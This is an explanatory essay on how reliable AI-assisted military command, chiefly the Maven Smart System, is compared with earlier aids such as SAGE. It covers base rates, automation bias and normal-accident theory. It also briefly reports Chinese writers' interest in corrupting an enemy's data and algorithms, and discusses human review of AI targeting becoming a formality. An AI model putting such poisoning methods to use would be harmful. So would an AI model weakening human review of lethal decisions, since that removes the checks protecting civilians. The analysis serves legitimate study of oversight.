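# Reliability of AI-assisted military command compared with earlier decision aids

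## What command systems do and what makes one reliable

Command and control (C2) covers the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander understands a situation, decides what to do and directs forces to do it. The formal American definition is narrower. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) defines C2 as a designated commander's exercise of authority over forces in pursuit of a mission, and calls the staff, buildings, radios and software that make this possible "C2 systems". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides the subject into who commands, what forces, when, where and how, and computers belong mostly to the "how".

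A decision aid is a system that processes data and offers a picture, a warning or a recommendation, while a person makes the decision. Armed forces have used computers in this role since the 1950s. Over the past decade they have begun to build aids on machine learning and, more recently, on language models. AI-assisted command is command that relies on these newer aids. Armed forces invest in them because of a doctrine of decision advantage, which holds that the side that decides faster and better than its enemy will win. The U.S. Air Force says the advantage goes to commanders who consistently make appropriate decisions faster than their opponents. Most of the argument about AI in command is about whether decisions are appropriate, which is much harder to measure than how fast they are made.

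### One target, from sensor to weapon

Suppose a satellite image of a wooded valley shows a long vehicle under the trees. It may be a mobile missile launcher or a timber lorry. An American staff would work through the six steps in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018): find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

To find the vehicle, analysts used to pick it out of the image by eye. Detection software can now draw a box around it first. The staff may then pursue the vehicle, keep looking, discard it, or enter it on the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. To fix it, analysts turn other sensors on the same spot, confirm what it is and exactly where it is, and estimate how long it will stay there. An aid helps by overlaying the separate reports on a single map. Tracking means keeping the vehicle in view. If the sensors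 lose it, the staff go back a step or start again.

Staff and commanders make most of the decision in the "target" step. Staff check the vehicle against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to any civilians nearby, and look for a weapon that can arrive in time. An aid may rank the options, and the commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves or refuses. Where a strike might kill civilians, the manual forbids the staff to decide by a numerical formula alone. The order then goes to a firing unit, and afterwards analysts assess what the weapon hit and whether to strike again.

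In target vetting, intelligence agencies check that the facts behind a target are right. In validation, operations staff check that striking it would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and advise keeping it for targets that analysts are likely to mischaracterise, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. Validation cannot replace vetting, because a lawful decision can still rest on wrong facts. If a file misidentifies a timber lorry as a missile launcher, a board may correctly conclude that a missile launcher is a lawful target and approve a strike on the lorry.

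### Earlier aids

In 1940 the Royal Air Force carried out the first half of this sequence by hand. Radar stations telephoned their reports to a central room, plotters merged them into tracks on a large map, and controllers directed fighters by radio. The map could be five minutes out of date, long enough for a propeller bomber at 225 miles an hour to fly about 19 miles and a jet at 600 to fly 50. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the US Air Force decided that manual plotting was too slow and paid for SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, whose first centre opened in 1958.

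SAGE took in radar data over telephone lines, formed tracks, and worked out which defences were within range. An operator pointed a light gun at a track on the screen, chose a defence and issued the order, which the computer sent on by teleprinter. The machine assembled the picture and listed the options, and a person chose, which is close to the division of labour in 2026. At sea, the Naval Tactical Data System did similar work on a smaller scale.

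Warning networks carry information up to national leaders and orders back down. The American one, the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, dates from just after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and in the 1960s it was a loose federation of nearly 160 computer systems at 81 sites. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its neighbours, the Joint Chiefs made a sound decision to move the intelligence ship USS *Liberty* away from the coast, but the network took more than 13 hours to deliver any of their five urgent messages. By then Israeli forces had attacked the ship and killed 34 Americans.

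Planning tools turn a commander's priorities into schedules. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes two that remain in use: the Theater Battle Management Core System, which has produced the US Air Force's daily flying orders for decades, and the artillery's Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System. Data links pass tracks and orders between machines without anyone relaying them by voice. Late versions of SAGE used one to send course corrections directly to interceptors' autopilots. The air-defence systems Aegis and Patriot, which the United States fielded in the 1980s, could fire automatically once operators switched that mode on.

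### What the Maven Smart System takes in and puts out

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, is the US military's main AI-enabled command and targeting platform. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. A senior Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000 in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The system has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

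*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is one of the fuller public descriptions of the system. It draws on official demonstrations, press reports, a recent book and unpublished Palantir documents, so it is a better guide to what the system can do than to how often the system is right.

The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. They include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and the positions of friendly forces. The main output is a shared map. On the display described in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), computer-vision software puts yellow boxes around possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.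 The detectors for satellite images cover many kinds of object, including missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. According to *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, an account of the Army's use of these detectors, the whole staff receives the results in real time, including the artillery's intelligence officer and the image analysts.

In the valley example, the long vehicle appears in a yellow box, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. When a user selects the vehicle, the system proposes and ranks aircraft or batteries that could strike it, and shows the distance, fuel and time needed for each. Once a human approves the strike, Maven sends the target data and fire order directly to the artillery's system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count this transfer among the defining functions of an AI decision aid because it removes the slow, error-prone retyping of information.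 The user can then watch the strike and its effects on the same screen.

Staff can also question a language model in ordinary English, give it documents, have it look for patterns across thousands of detections, and ask it for courses of action, meaning candidate plans to put before a commander. Until 2026 the model was Anthropic's Claude. After a contract dispute over limits on its use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and CSIS could not yet tell which model would replace it. Error rates measured on the old model may not hold for the new one, even if the screens stay the same.

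CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, because people still validate the machine's labels. Figures support the claim about speed, but the claim about judgement rests on the existence of a human check. Evidence is needed to establish how well such checks work.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

The term "AI" covers software that fails in quite different ways. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one type of military system often does not apply to another, and they would like people to drop the term from the debate wherever possible. Three types of system matter for command.

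In rule-based software, programmers specify what the machine should do in each case. SAGE worked this way, as did the decision-support systems of the 1970s, which Wood and colleagues describe as relying on intricate decision trees. The same input gives the same output, and after a failure an engineer can usually find the rule responsible. The software can fail when programmers did not anticipate a situation or anticipated it incorrectly.

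A trained classifier uses statistical patterns instead of such a list. It learns the patterns that separate launchers from lorries from labelled examples, which in Maven's case were millions of images, according to Tom's Hardware. Its output is a label, usually with a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the yellow box appears. A lower threshold finds more launchers but also mistakes more lorries for launchers. Accuracy also depends on how closely the scene resembles the training images. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through exercises, reports that soldiers noticed the algorithms getting worse as the weather changed. They had developers at hand who could improve the software. A unit without developers would have had to notice the drop and keep using the software as it was.

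Language models learn from very broad collections of text and produce text, which makes them flexible but hard to score. The box a detector draws around an object is right or wrong, but a summary of forty intelligence reports can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the report that mattered, and two competent officers may disagree about which of three plans is best.

Maven combines rules that control which data each user may see, classifiers that find objects, and a language model that answers questions about those objects. A single accuracy figure therefore cannot describe the whole system.

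### Four meanings of "reliable"

The reliability of a command system can mean the machine's own error rates, the quality of the decisions people reach with its help, results in combat, or how rarely it contributes to a catastrophe. A system can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

Even an accurate detection aid can produce mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose an aid detects 95% of real targets and correctly clears 95% of everything else. In an area with 10,000 objects, 2% of them targets, it would on average flag 190 of the 200 targets and 490 of the 9,800 other objects, so about 72% of its alarms would be false.

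| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Other objects | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Of 680 alerts, 190 are correct, which gives the aid a precision of about 28%. The software is working properly, but lorries so outnumber launchers that 5% of the lorries is more than 95% of the launchers. In an armoured division's assembly area, where perhaps 20% of objects are targets, the same error rates would give a precision of about 83%. To reach even 90% in the first area, the aid would have to clear roughly 99.8% of non-targets. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a commander who doesn't know the share of real targets in the place where the aid will work, and a trial on images crowded with tanks will make any detector look more precise than it would be where targets are rarer.

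**The joint decision.** A person stands between the alert and the weapon. Suppose an analyst reviews all 680 alerts, is also right 95% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the machine. The analyst passes about 180 real targets and 25 false ones, which raises precision from 28% to 88%. The analyst also rejects about ten real launchers, in addition to the ten that never raised an alert.

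The assumption that the software and the analyst make unrelated mistakes is weak, because the shadow that caused the software's error may also mislead the analyst, and analysts may get used to agreeing. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because it gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting advice that is right. Automation bias can make a team less reliable even when its software is more accurate. In an invented example, an older aid that is right only 90% of the time on both counts raises 980 false alarms, but its users distrust it and reject nine in ten, so 98 remain. The newer aid raises only 490, but its users have come to trust it and reject only half, so 245 remain. Testing the software alone therefore cannot show how reliable command will be.

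**The outcome in combat.** A force can identify a target correctly and hit it on time without achieving its objective. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that this can happen when nobody ties the strike clearly enough to its purpose. Similarly, SAGE produced its tracks and assigned its interceptors, yet the large Sky Shield exercises indicated that the defence as a whole would have stopped only about a quarter of attacking bombers. Outcomes also depend on luck as well as judgement. A targeted launcher may drive off a minute before impact, and a careless guess may turn out to be right. Decision quality therefore refers to how sound a choice was given what the commander could have known at the time, regardless of the outcome.

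Averages hide rare disasters almost completely. A report on typical message delays in 1967 would barely have reflected the five messages that failed to reach the *Liberty*. Testing doesn't help much either, because after a thousand trials without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in a thousand. Harper reported that Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. Across that many targets, a rate of three in a thousand would mean 39 catastrophes. Even if an aid halves the chance of a disastrous error in each decision, the expected number of disasters rises fivefold if the aid lets a headquarters make ten times as many decisions.

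## The case that AI will make command faster and better

Supporters of AI in command expect it to help commanders decide sooner and make sounder decisions by drawing on more of the available information. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) presents this view in full. JADC2 is a plan to connect the sensors and commanders of all the American services, and the Pentagon later added "Combined" to the name (CJADC2) to include allies. Each service had traditionally built its own tactical network, and Army networks could not exchange data with those of the Navy or Air Force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2)* (2022). General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the aim as "dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision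 making", C4ISRNET (2022) reported.

The Department of Defense promises that American forces will be able to "act inside an adversary's decision cycle". The idea comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist.

### Boyd's loop

Boyd's OODA loop divides military decision-making into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. A staff observes by collecting reports on its own forces and the enemy's, and orients itself by working out what the enemy is doing and why. The commander then decides on a course of action and the force carries it out, which changes the situation and starts the next round.

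The value of a faster decision loop depends on how quickly the enemy moves. Suppose an enemy artillery battery moves every four hours, and a satellite photographs it at a random moment during its stay. A headquarters that needs six hours to turn the image into a strike will always strike after the battery has left, and cutting the time to five hours doesn't help. If it cuts the time to three hours, it will catch the battery a quarter of the time, and at one hour it will catch it three-quarters of the time.

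Boyd wanted more than well-timed strikes. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, read him as saying that a force should attack the enemy's orientation, so that the enemy's decisions slow down and eventually collapse. A commander who is still working out the last move gives orders for a situation that has passed, and falls further behind with each round. Clark and his co-authors think orientation is the right stage to attack today, because cheap drones and commercial satellites make it almost impossible to stop an enemy from observing.

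### What AI adds to the network

Network-centric warfare, the American doctrine of the 1990s and 2000s, also promised faster and better command. RAND, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, quoted a 2001 version of the argument by David Alberts and John Garstka in its 2005 study of a trial of the Link 16 data link in fighter aircraft. The argument has four steps:

1. A well-networked force shares information better.
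2. Sharing improves the information and gives units a common awareness of the situation.
3. Common awareness lets units coordinate themselves, keeps them going for longer and speeds up command.
4. All of this greatly increases the force's effectiveness.

The second step depends on somebody having time to read what the network delivers. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the growth in data threatens to overwhelm the means of collecting it, and that existing decision processes are falling behind. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, cite research finding that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They want AI to turn raw reports into structured data and pass each level of command only what it needs. A platoon leader might get a terrain analysis, while a theatre headquarters gets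 a supply forecast.

AI should also help with the third step by proposing plans, which a network alone does not do. In the case of the long vehicle in the wooded valley, software would check every image of the region, including those no analyst would have had time to open, and combine what it finds with other reports into a clearer picture. A planning tool would then propose several responses, perhaps an air strike, artillery, jamming or continued watching, and the commander would choose sooner because the plans would be nearly finished. The enemy's headquarters, still doing all this by hand, would have to respond to an attack it did not yet understand while the next one was on its way.

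Speeding up one stage of the command cycle speeds up the whole cycle by less. In a hypothetical ten-hour cycle, a staff spends four hours collecting information, three analysing it, two getting approval and one sending out orders. If software cuts the analysis to one minute, that stage becomes 180 times faster, but the cycle still takes about seven hours. Approval then takes up more than a quarter of the time, so it becomes the obvious stage to cut next.

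The Department of Defense expects AI tools to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", under which a senior commander authorises a type of action in advance and subordinates carry it out when the specified event occurs. This would certainly be faster. But the senior commander would make the judgement before anyone had seen the particular target, so this part of the gain in speed would not come from better information.

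### Mosaic warfare

Clark and his co-authors wrote for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They argue for "decision-centric" warfare, which aims to improve one's own decisions and worsen the enemy's. They fault network-centric warfare for relying on a theatre commander who can see everything and reach everyone, since China or Russia would jam the communications links. In their scheme, software tracks which forces a commander can communicate with at any given time, and the commander controls those forces.

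DARPA's version of the idea is mosaic warfare, which replaces some large, expensive, multipurpose units with many smaller ones that each do one or two things. A frigate and several unmanned vessels might replace three destroyers. In DARPA's example, four F-16 fighters face four enemy jets. If the Air Force sends four cheap drones ahead, each with different sensors or weapons, the enemy has far more to work out.

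AI is essential to the scheme because no human staff could keep assigning so many units. The commander sets the tasks, and units "bid" for them according to how well placed they are, much as drivers do on a ride-hailing app. The software then assembles the winning bids into courses of action. The expected benefit, according to a paper for NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, is an "optionality advantage", a larger and more varied set of courses of action than the opponent has. The Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, suggests this may be the most effective military use of AI.

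Clark and colleagues measure the complexity of a force as the natural logarithm of the number of different combinations of sensor, command post and weapon it could form. A fighter that relies on its own radar, pilot and missiles has one combination and scores 0. A group with five sensors, two command posts and six weapons, all able to connect, has 60 and scores about 4.1. However, a force could score highly even if most of its combinations were useless.

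Three wargames tested a mosaic force against a traditional force of about equal strength. A simplified stand-in for the planning software offered the mosaic players three courses of action at a time. Players who disliked all three had to change their instructions and run it again, because the rules did not let them write their own plan. The mosaic teams planned faster and more consistently than the traditional teams. In the third game, the traditional team spent so long on its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth.

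The games are fair evidence that such software could speed up planning, if it worked as the organisers assumed, but weaker evidence that it would improve decisions. Players tended to accept the software's proposals without much question, and the mosaic side had more people, which may have helped it plan more actions at once. Clark and his co-authors acknowledge both problems. The case for mosaic warfare also depends heavily on complexity confusing the opposing commander, which the games could not test because the organisers scripted the enemy's moves.

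Clark and his co-authors thought Project Maven, as it stood in 2020, offered only a small gain because it helped the Pentagon read images faster without changing how it fought.

### The "AI-first" memo and NATO's purchase

In January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, whose department the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued a memorandum ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). One of the memorandum's seven leading projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

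When Hegseth writes that "speed wins", he mostly means how fast the department adopts AI. He wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how far a model behaves as people intend. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* followed in April, and the service's secretary, Troy Meink, told its leaders that carrying out the strategy was "not optional".

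This extends Boyd's race from the battlefield to procurement, but adopting new models quickly can slow command down. Officers may well plan faster with an older model they know well than with a new one. A 30-day schedule also leaves testers little time to find out how often a new model is wrong.

NATO makes more modest claims. It bought a version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the announcement by the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, promises better fusion of intelligence, targeting, awareness and planning, as well as "accelerated decision-making". In it, General Markus Laubenthal, chief of staff at NATO's military headquarters, said the system "adds a true operational value", although his command had not yet started using it. That August, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre was preparing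 to use the system in exercises and described it as the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). Vice Admiral Morley, quoted by the defence publisher Janes, was more cautious than Laubenthal: "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

### "Intelligentised" warfare

Chinese military writers also use Boyd's loop. They say war has moved from a mechanised age to an "informationised" one, in which networks carry information, and is heading for an "intelligentised" one, in which AI helps make decisions. In its 2019 defence white paper, China described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", as the online journal War on the Rocks notes.

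*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) surveys 52 articles that Chinese party, state and military outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military. Several writers argue that networks only sent information faster, whereas AI will speed up the entire decision loop. They expect the side with better algorithms to see through the "fog" that forms when a staff cannot process its data in time. They also expect AI to give commanders more flexible options, and some expect it to cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds. People could not make decisions that quickly, yet most of the writers want people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level. According to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Chinese theorists expect the advantage to go to the side that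 better combines human creativity with machine calculation.

The Chinese articles discuss at length attacks on the enemy's data and algorithms, which would cause enemy commanders to make errors of judgement. They also acknowledge that corrupted data, disguises and unfamiliar tactics could defeat AI, and several writers fear that autonomous weapons would fail to tell civilians from soldiers.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan found an open debate and no settled doctrine. Kania (2021) expects China's approach to differ from the American one because its strategic culture, organisation and military needs are different. Agreement between the rivals is also weak support for the theory, because Chinese strategists have been drawing lessons from American operations since the 1991 Gulf War.

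### The cost of slow and unaided command

Supporters respond to calls for more checks by pointing out that people also die because of delays. In 1967, a sound order that would have moved the USS *Liberty* out of danger arrived too late. According to the Congressional Research Service, Pentagon officials have argued that future wars may require decisions within hours, minutes or even seconds, while the process in use in 2022 took days.

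The artillery battery example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the three-hour process picks the wrong target 2% of the time and the one-hour process 6% of the time, and that wrongly chosen targets, such as farm buildings, never move. In 100 strikes, the slow process destroys about 25 batteries and hits two wrong targets, while the fast one destroys about 70 and hits six. The fast process has three times the error rate, but both make about one wrong strike for every 12 batteries destroyed, and the fast one leaves far fewer guns firing. A commander under bombardment might reasonably prefer it, even though the four additional wrong strikes could kill people in those buildings.

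Supporters add that staffs already make many mistakes without AI. Matei and Reed describe planners copying and reconciling spreadsheets by hand, which introduces errors and leaves the results out of date. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people working without AI in a US Air Force experiment took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which only 48% were viable. An AI aid therefore has to outperform a tired staff officer using a spreadsheet, but it does not have to be perfect. Matei and Reed accept that officers may trust AI too much, and that senior commanders may start to micromanage once they can see everything.

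A faster aid could also leave more time for judgement. If software does an hour's reading in a minute, the staff can spend the time saved checking the target or move on to the next one. The case for better decisions depends on which they do, and neither the 2022 strategy nor the 2026 memorandum specifies this.

### What the doctrine predicts

"Faster and better" covers at least seven predictions, and supporters commit themselves to some much more firmly than to others.

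| Prediction | A fair measure | Who states it |
|---|---|---|
| Quicker decisions | Time from first detection to order, over the whole cycle | Nearly everyone, including the Department of Defense and NCIA |
| More options | Distinct, workable courses of action produced in a fixed time | Clark and colleagues; NIDS |
| More valid plans | Share of plans that independent officers judge workable | Henley; official strategies only imply it |
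| Fewer errors | Wrong identifications and missed targets, per decision and in total | Matei and Reed; official strategies only imply it |
| Fewer staff | People needed for the same number of decisions of the same quality | Implied |
| Less harm to civilians | Civilians killed or injured, per strike and in total | Implied at most |
| A slower, more confused enemy | Delays and mistakes by a live opposing staff | Clark and colleagues; DARPA |

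Supporters state most plainly that AI will speed up command and give commanders more options, and these effects are also the easiest to measure. The claim that AI will reduce the need for staff is an inference from remarks such as Matei and Reed's description of AI as an extension of the commander's staff. Clark and his co-authors likewise want software to help junior commanders who have no planners of their own. Neither the 2022 strategy nor the 2026 memorandum mentions civilian harm. A supporter could argue that better identification will reduce mistaken strikes, provided that a faster headquarters doesn't cancel the gain by striking more often.

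The Department of War requires figures on how quickly units deploy AI, how long operational cycles take, how much people use the systems and what "mission impact" the systems have. It doesn't define mission impact or require error rates. Continued funding will depend largely on usage and mission impact, so officials could keep funding a popular tool that is often wrong unless they define impact carefully.

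Error rates may be hard to determine once a system is in use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects in 2026. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

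A fair test would also have to measure speed and quality together, because almost any headquarters can decide faster if it checks less. One way is to give staffs with and without AI the same amount of time and compare their plans.

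## The case that automation replaces old errors with new ones

Sceptics of automation worry most about how a staff performs when its software is wrong, which a comparison of plans drawn up under ordinary conditions would not show. Few of them dispute that machines can beat people at routine tasks. They argue that handing over those tasks changes the remaining work and the people who do it, making some kinds of failure more likely and much larger. Most of their evidence comes from power stations, cockpits and air-defence batteries, and not all of it applies equally well to a headquarters.

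### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. It describes how a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. These are the hardest parts of the job, and the operator now has less practice at them.

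An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After months of watching a screen, the expert becomes something like a novice, and takes back the controls only when something has already gone wrong. Knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also need time to understand what the process is doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who must take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

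Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. It also makes little sense to ask operators to check a computer's decisions, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than they do.

Analysts searching for the missile launcher once opened hundreds of images, most of them easy to judge. If software clears the easy ones, a new analyst sees mainly doubtful shapes under trees and may never learn what an ordinary timber lorry looks like from above. The finding about quiet displays fits an air-defence crew better than a targeting cell, which usually gets too many alerts. Both have the problem of checking a machine that is supposed to do the job better than they can.

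Bainbridge did not conclude that people should do without automation. She cites a study in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, which suggests that aids help most when there is a lot to do. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. A force that adopts AI partly to save on training would therefore be cutting it where it may be needed most.

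### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal-accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another lecturer can take the class, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be very rare.

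Four things failed at Three Mile Island, according to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, and the operators could have handled any one of them alone. Together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that added safeguards increase complexity and so may create new kinds of accident, as at Chernobyl, where a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

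By this reasoning, some improvements that make command faster also make it more dangerous. Someone who retypes target coordinates has a chance to notice that they fall on a school. Maven's direct link to the artillery removes that chance along with the copying errors. Each additional data source also adds ways for one fault to affect another.

Normal-accident theory covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. It excludes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. Many dangerous systems have also become safer because they were made simpler or their parts were less tightly linked, as happened in air traffic control once technology allowed planes to fly in separate lanes. According to a rival theory, high-reliability theory, organisations such as aircraft carrier crews can run hazardous technology with very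 few accidents if they train hard and learn from their mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in America's nuclear forces and found that normal-accident theory explained them better.

### How armed forces buy software

Both theories focus on what happens after a system enters service. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that many accidents begin years earlier, when officials and contractors decide what the software should do. American military software projects have typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers or sailors try it near the end, when changes are expensive. One study of military aviation mishaps found that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affected safety came at the concept stage.

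When designers consult users late, they produce confusing controls, fail to discover how crews will really use the system, and learn of faults too late to fix them cheaply. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

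The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker in 2017, and ten sailors died. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens, which crew members regularly switched off to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The Navy surveyed its crews only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Investigators often overlook the role of system design. Ding found that the official report on the *Vincennes* shootdown refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never to the company that developed the ship's combat system.

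Ding's positive example is the 2021 airlift from Kabul, which moved more than 120,000 people. The Air Force scheduled flights with a tool that its software unit, Kessel Run, had developed by repeatedly testing it with users. When the tool began to fail under the load, the unit repaired it within 12 hours, with advice from its users.

Three accidents and one success, all American, cannot establish how much the waterfall method adds to the risk. Since the Pentagon bought most of its software this way, most of its software accidents would probably involve waterfall projects even if the method were harmless. *Accidents, Normal* similarly criticizes accident investigators for blaming whatever conditions they find and never examining plants that had the same conditions but no accident. Testing Ding's theory would require accident rates for systems developed with and without the waterfall method.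 Dhahran and the *McCain* are still good evidence that earlier contact with users could have exposed particular faults.

The argument is partly encouraging for AI, because the 18th Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven with soldiers and programmers working together, much as Ding recommends. The 2026 drive for speed could undo that advantage. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call the removal of old barriers overdue, but they argue that the Pentagon has not built up its ability to evaluate what it buys. In May it increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars, but assigned no office or money to it. Rapid releases are the opposite of waterfall development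 only if users' complaints lead to changes. Otherwise crews will receive new software more often, but other people will still have made the important choices beforehand.

### Time to notice an error

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) argues that the damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before somebody corrects it. A faster machine does more damage in the same interval. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms helped drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10 percent within minutes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but nobody can impose a similar halt on both sides of a war.

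Admiral Brad Cooper, whom Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Some of those hours were only delay, but in others a second analyst looked at the image or a newer picture arrived. Suppose a headquarters has six review teams working around the clock, which gives it 144 team-hours a day. If it reviews 24 proposed targets a day, each gets six hours of a team's attention, but at 1,000 a day each gets less than nine minutes unless the headquarters hires more reviewers or reviews only some of the targets.

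The time a reviewer needs depends on the error. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, suggests a minimum of five seconds for human decisions and considers anything under three too short for real judgement. Scharre describes an American weapons officer in Kosovo in 1999 who was steering a bomb by its camera towards a suspected radar. The picture cleared 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple, and with three seconds left the officer diverted the bomb into a field. Nine seconds were enough because the mistake was visible on the screen. If a target file lists the wrong occupant for a building, looking at the file for longer won't reveal the mistake, so the reviewer needs time to consult a source that the software did not use.

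A force can do more checking without becoming weaker. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan put more effort into learning what normal civilian life looked like around a target. CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, concluded that this and similar changes reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions.

### What the view predicts for AI

Applied to AI-assisted command, these arguments predict fewer small errors, rarer but larger failures, and human approval that becomes a formality.

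Suppose a force makes 1,000 identifications a day. Analysts working by hand get 2% of them wrong, and their errors are independent, so the force makes about 20 mistakes a day and almost never more than 40. It then gives every headquarters the same detector, which makes five mistakes on 99 days out of 100. On the other day, perhaps after the first snow or a change in the enemy's camouflage, it makes 500. The detector averages about ten mistakes a day, half the human rate, but a 30-day trial would have about a 74% chance of including no such day.

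Scharre argues that different people tend to make different mistakes, whereas a flaw in one machine is likely to exist in every copy. Scharre was writing about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without approval, and recommends keeping a person in the process to stop a failing system. When a detector serves as a decision aid, 500 wrong identifications need not lead to 500 wrong strikes, because an alert reviewer might reject the first few and switch it off.

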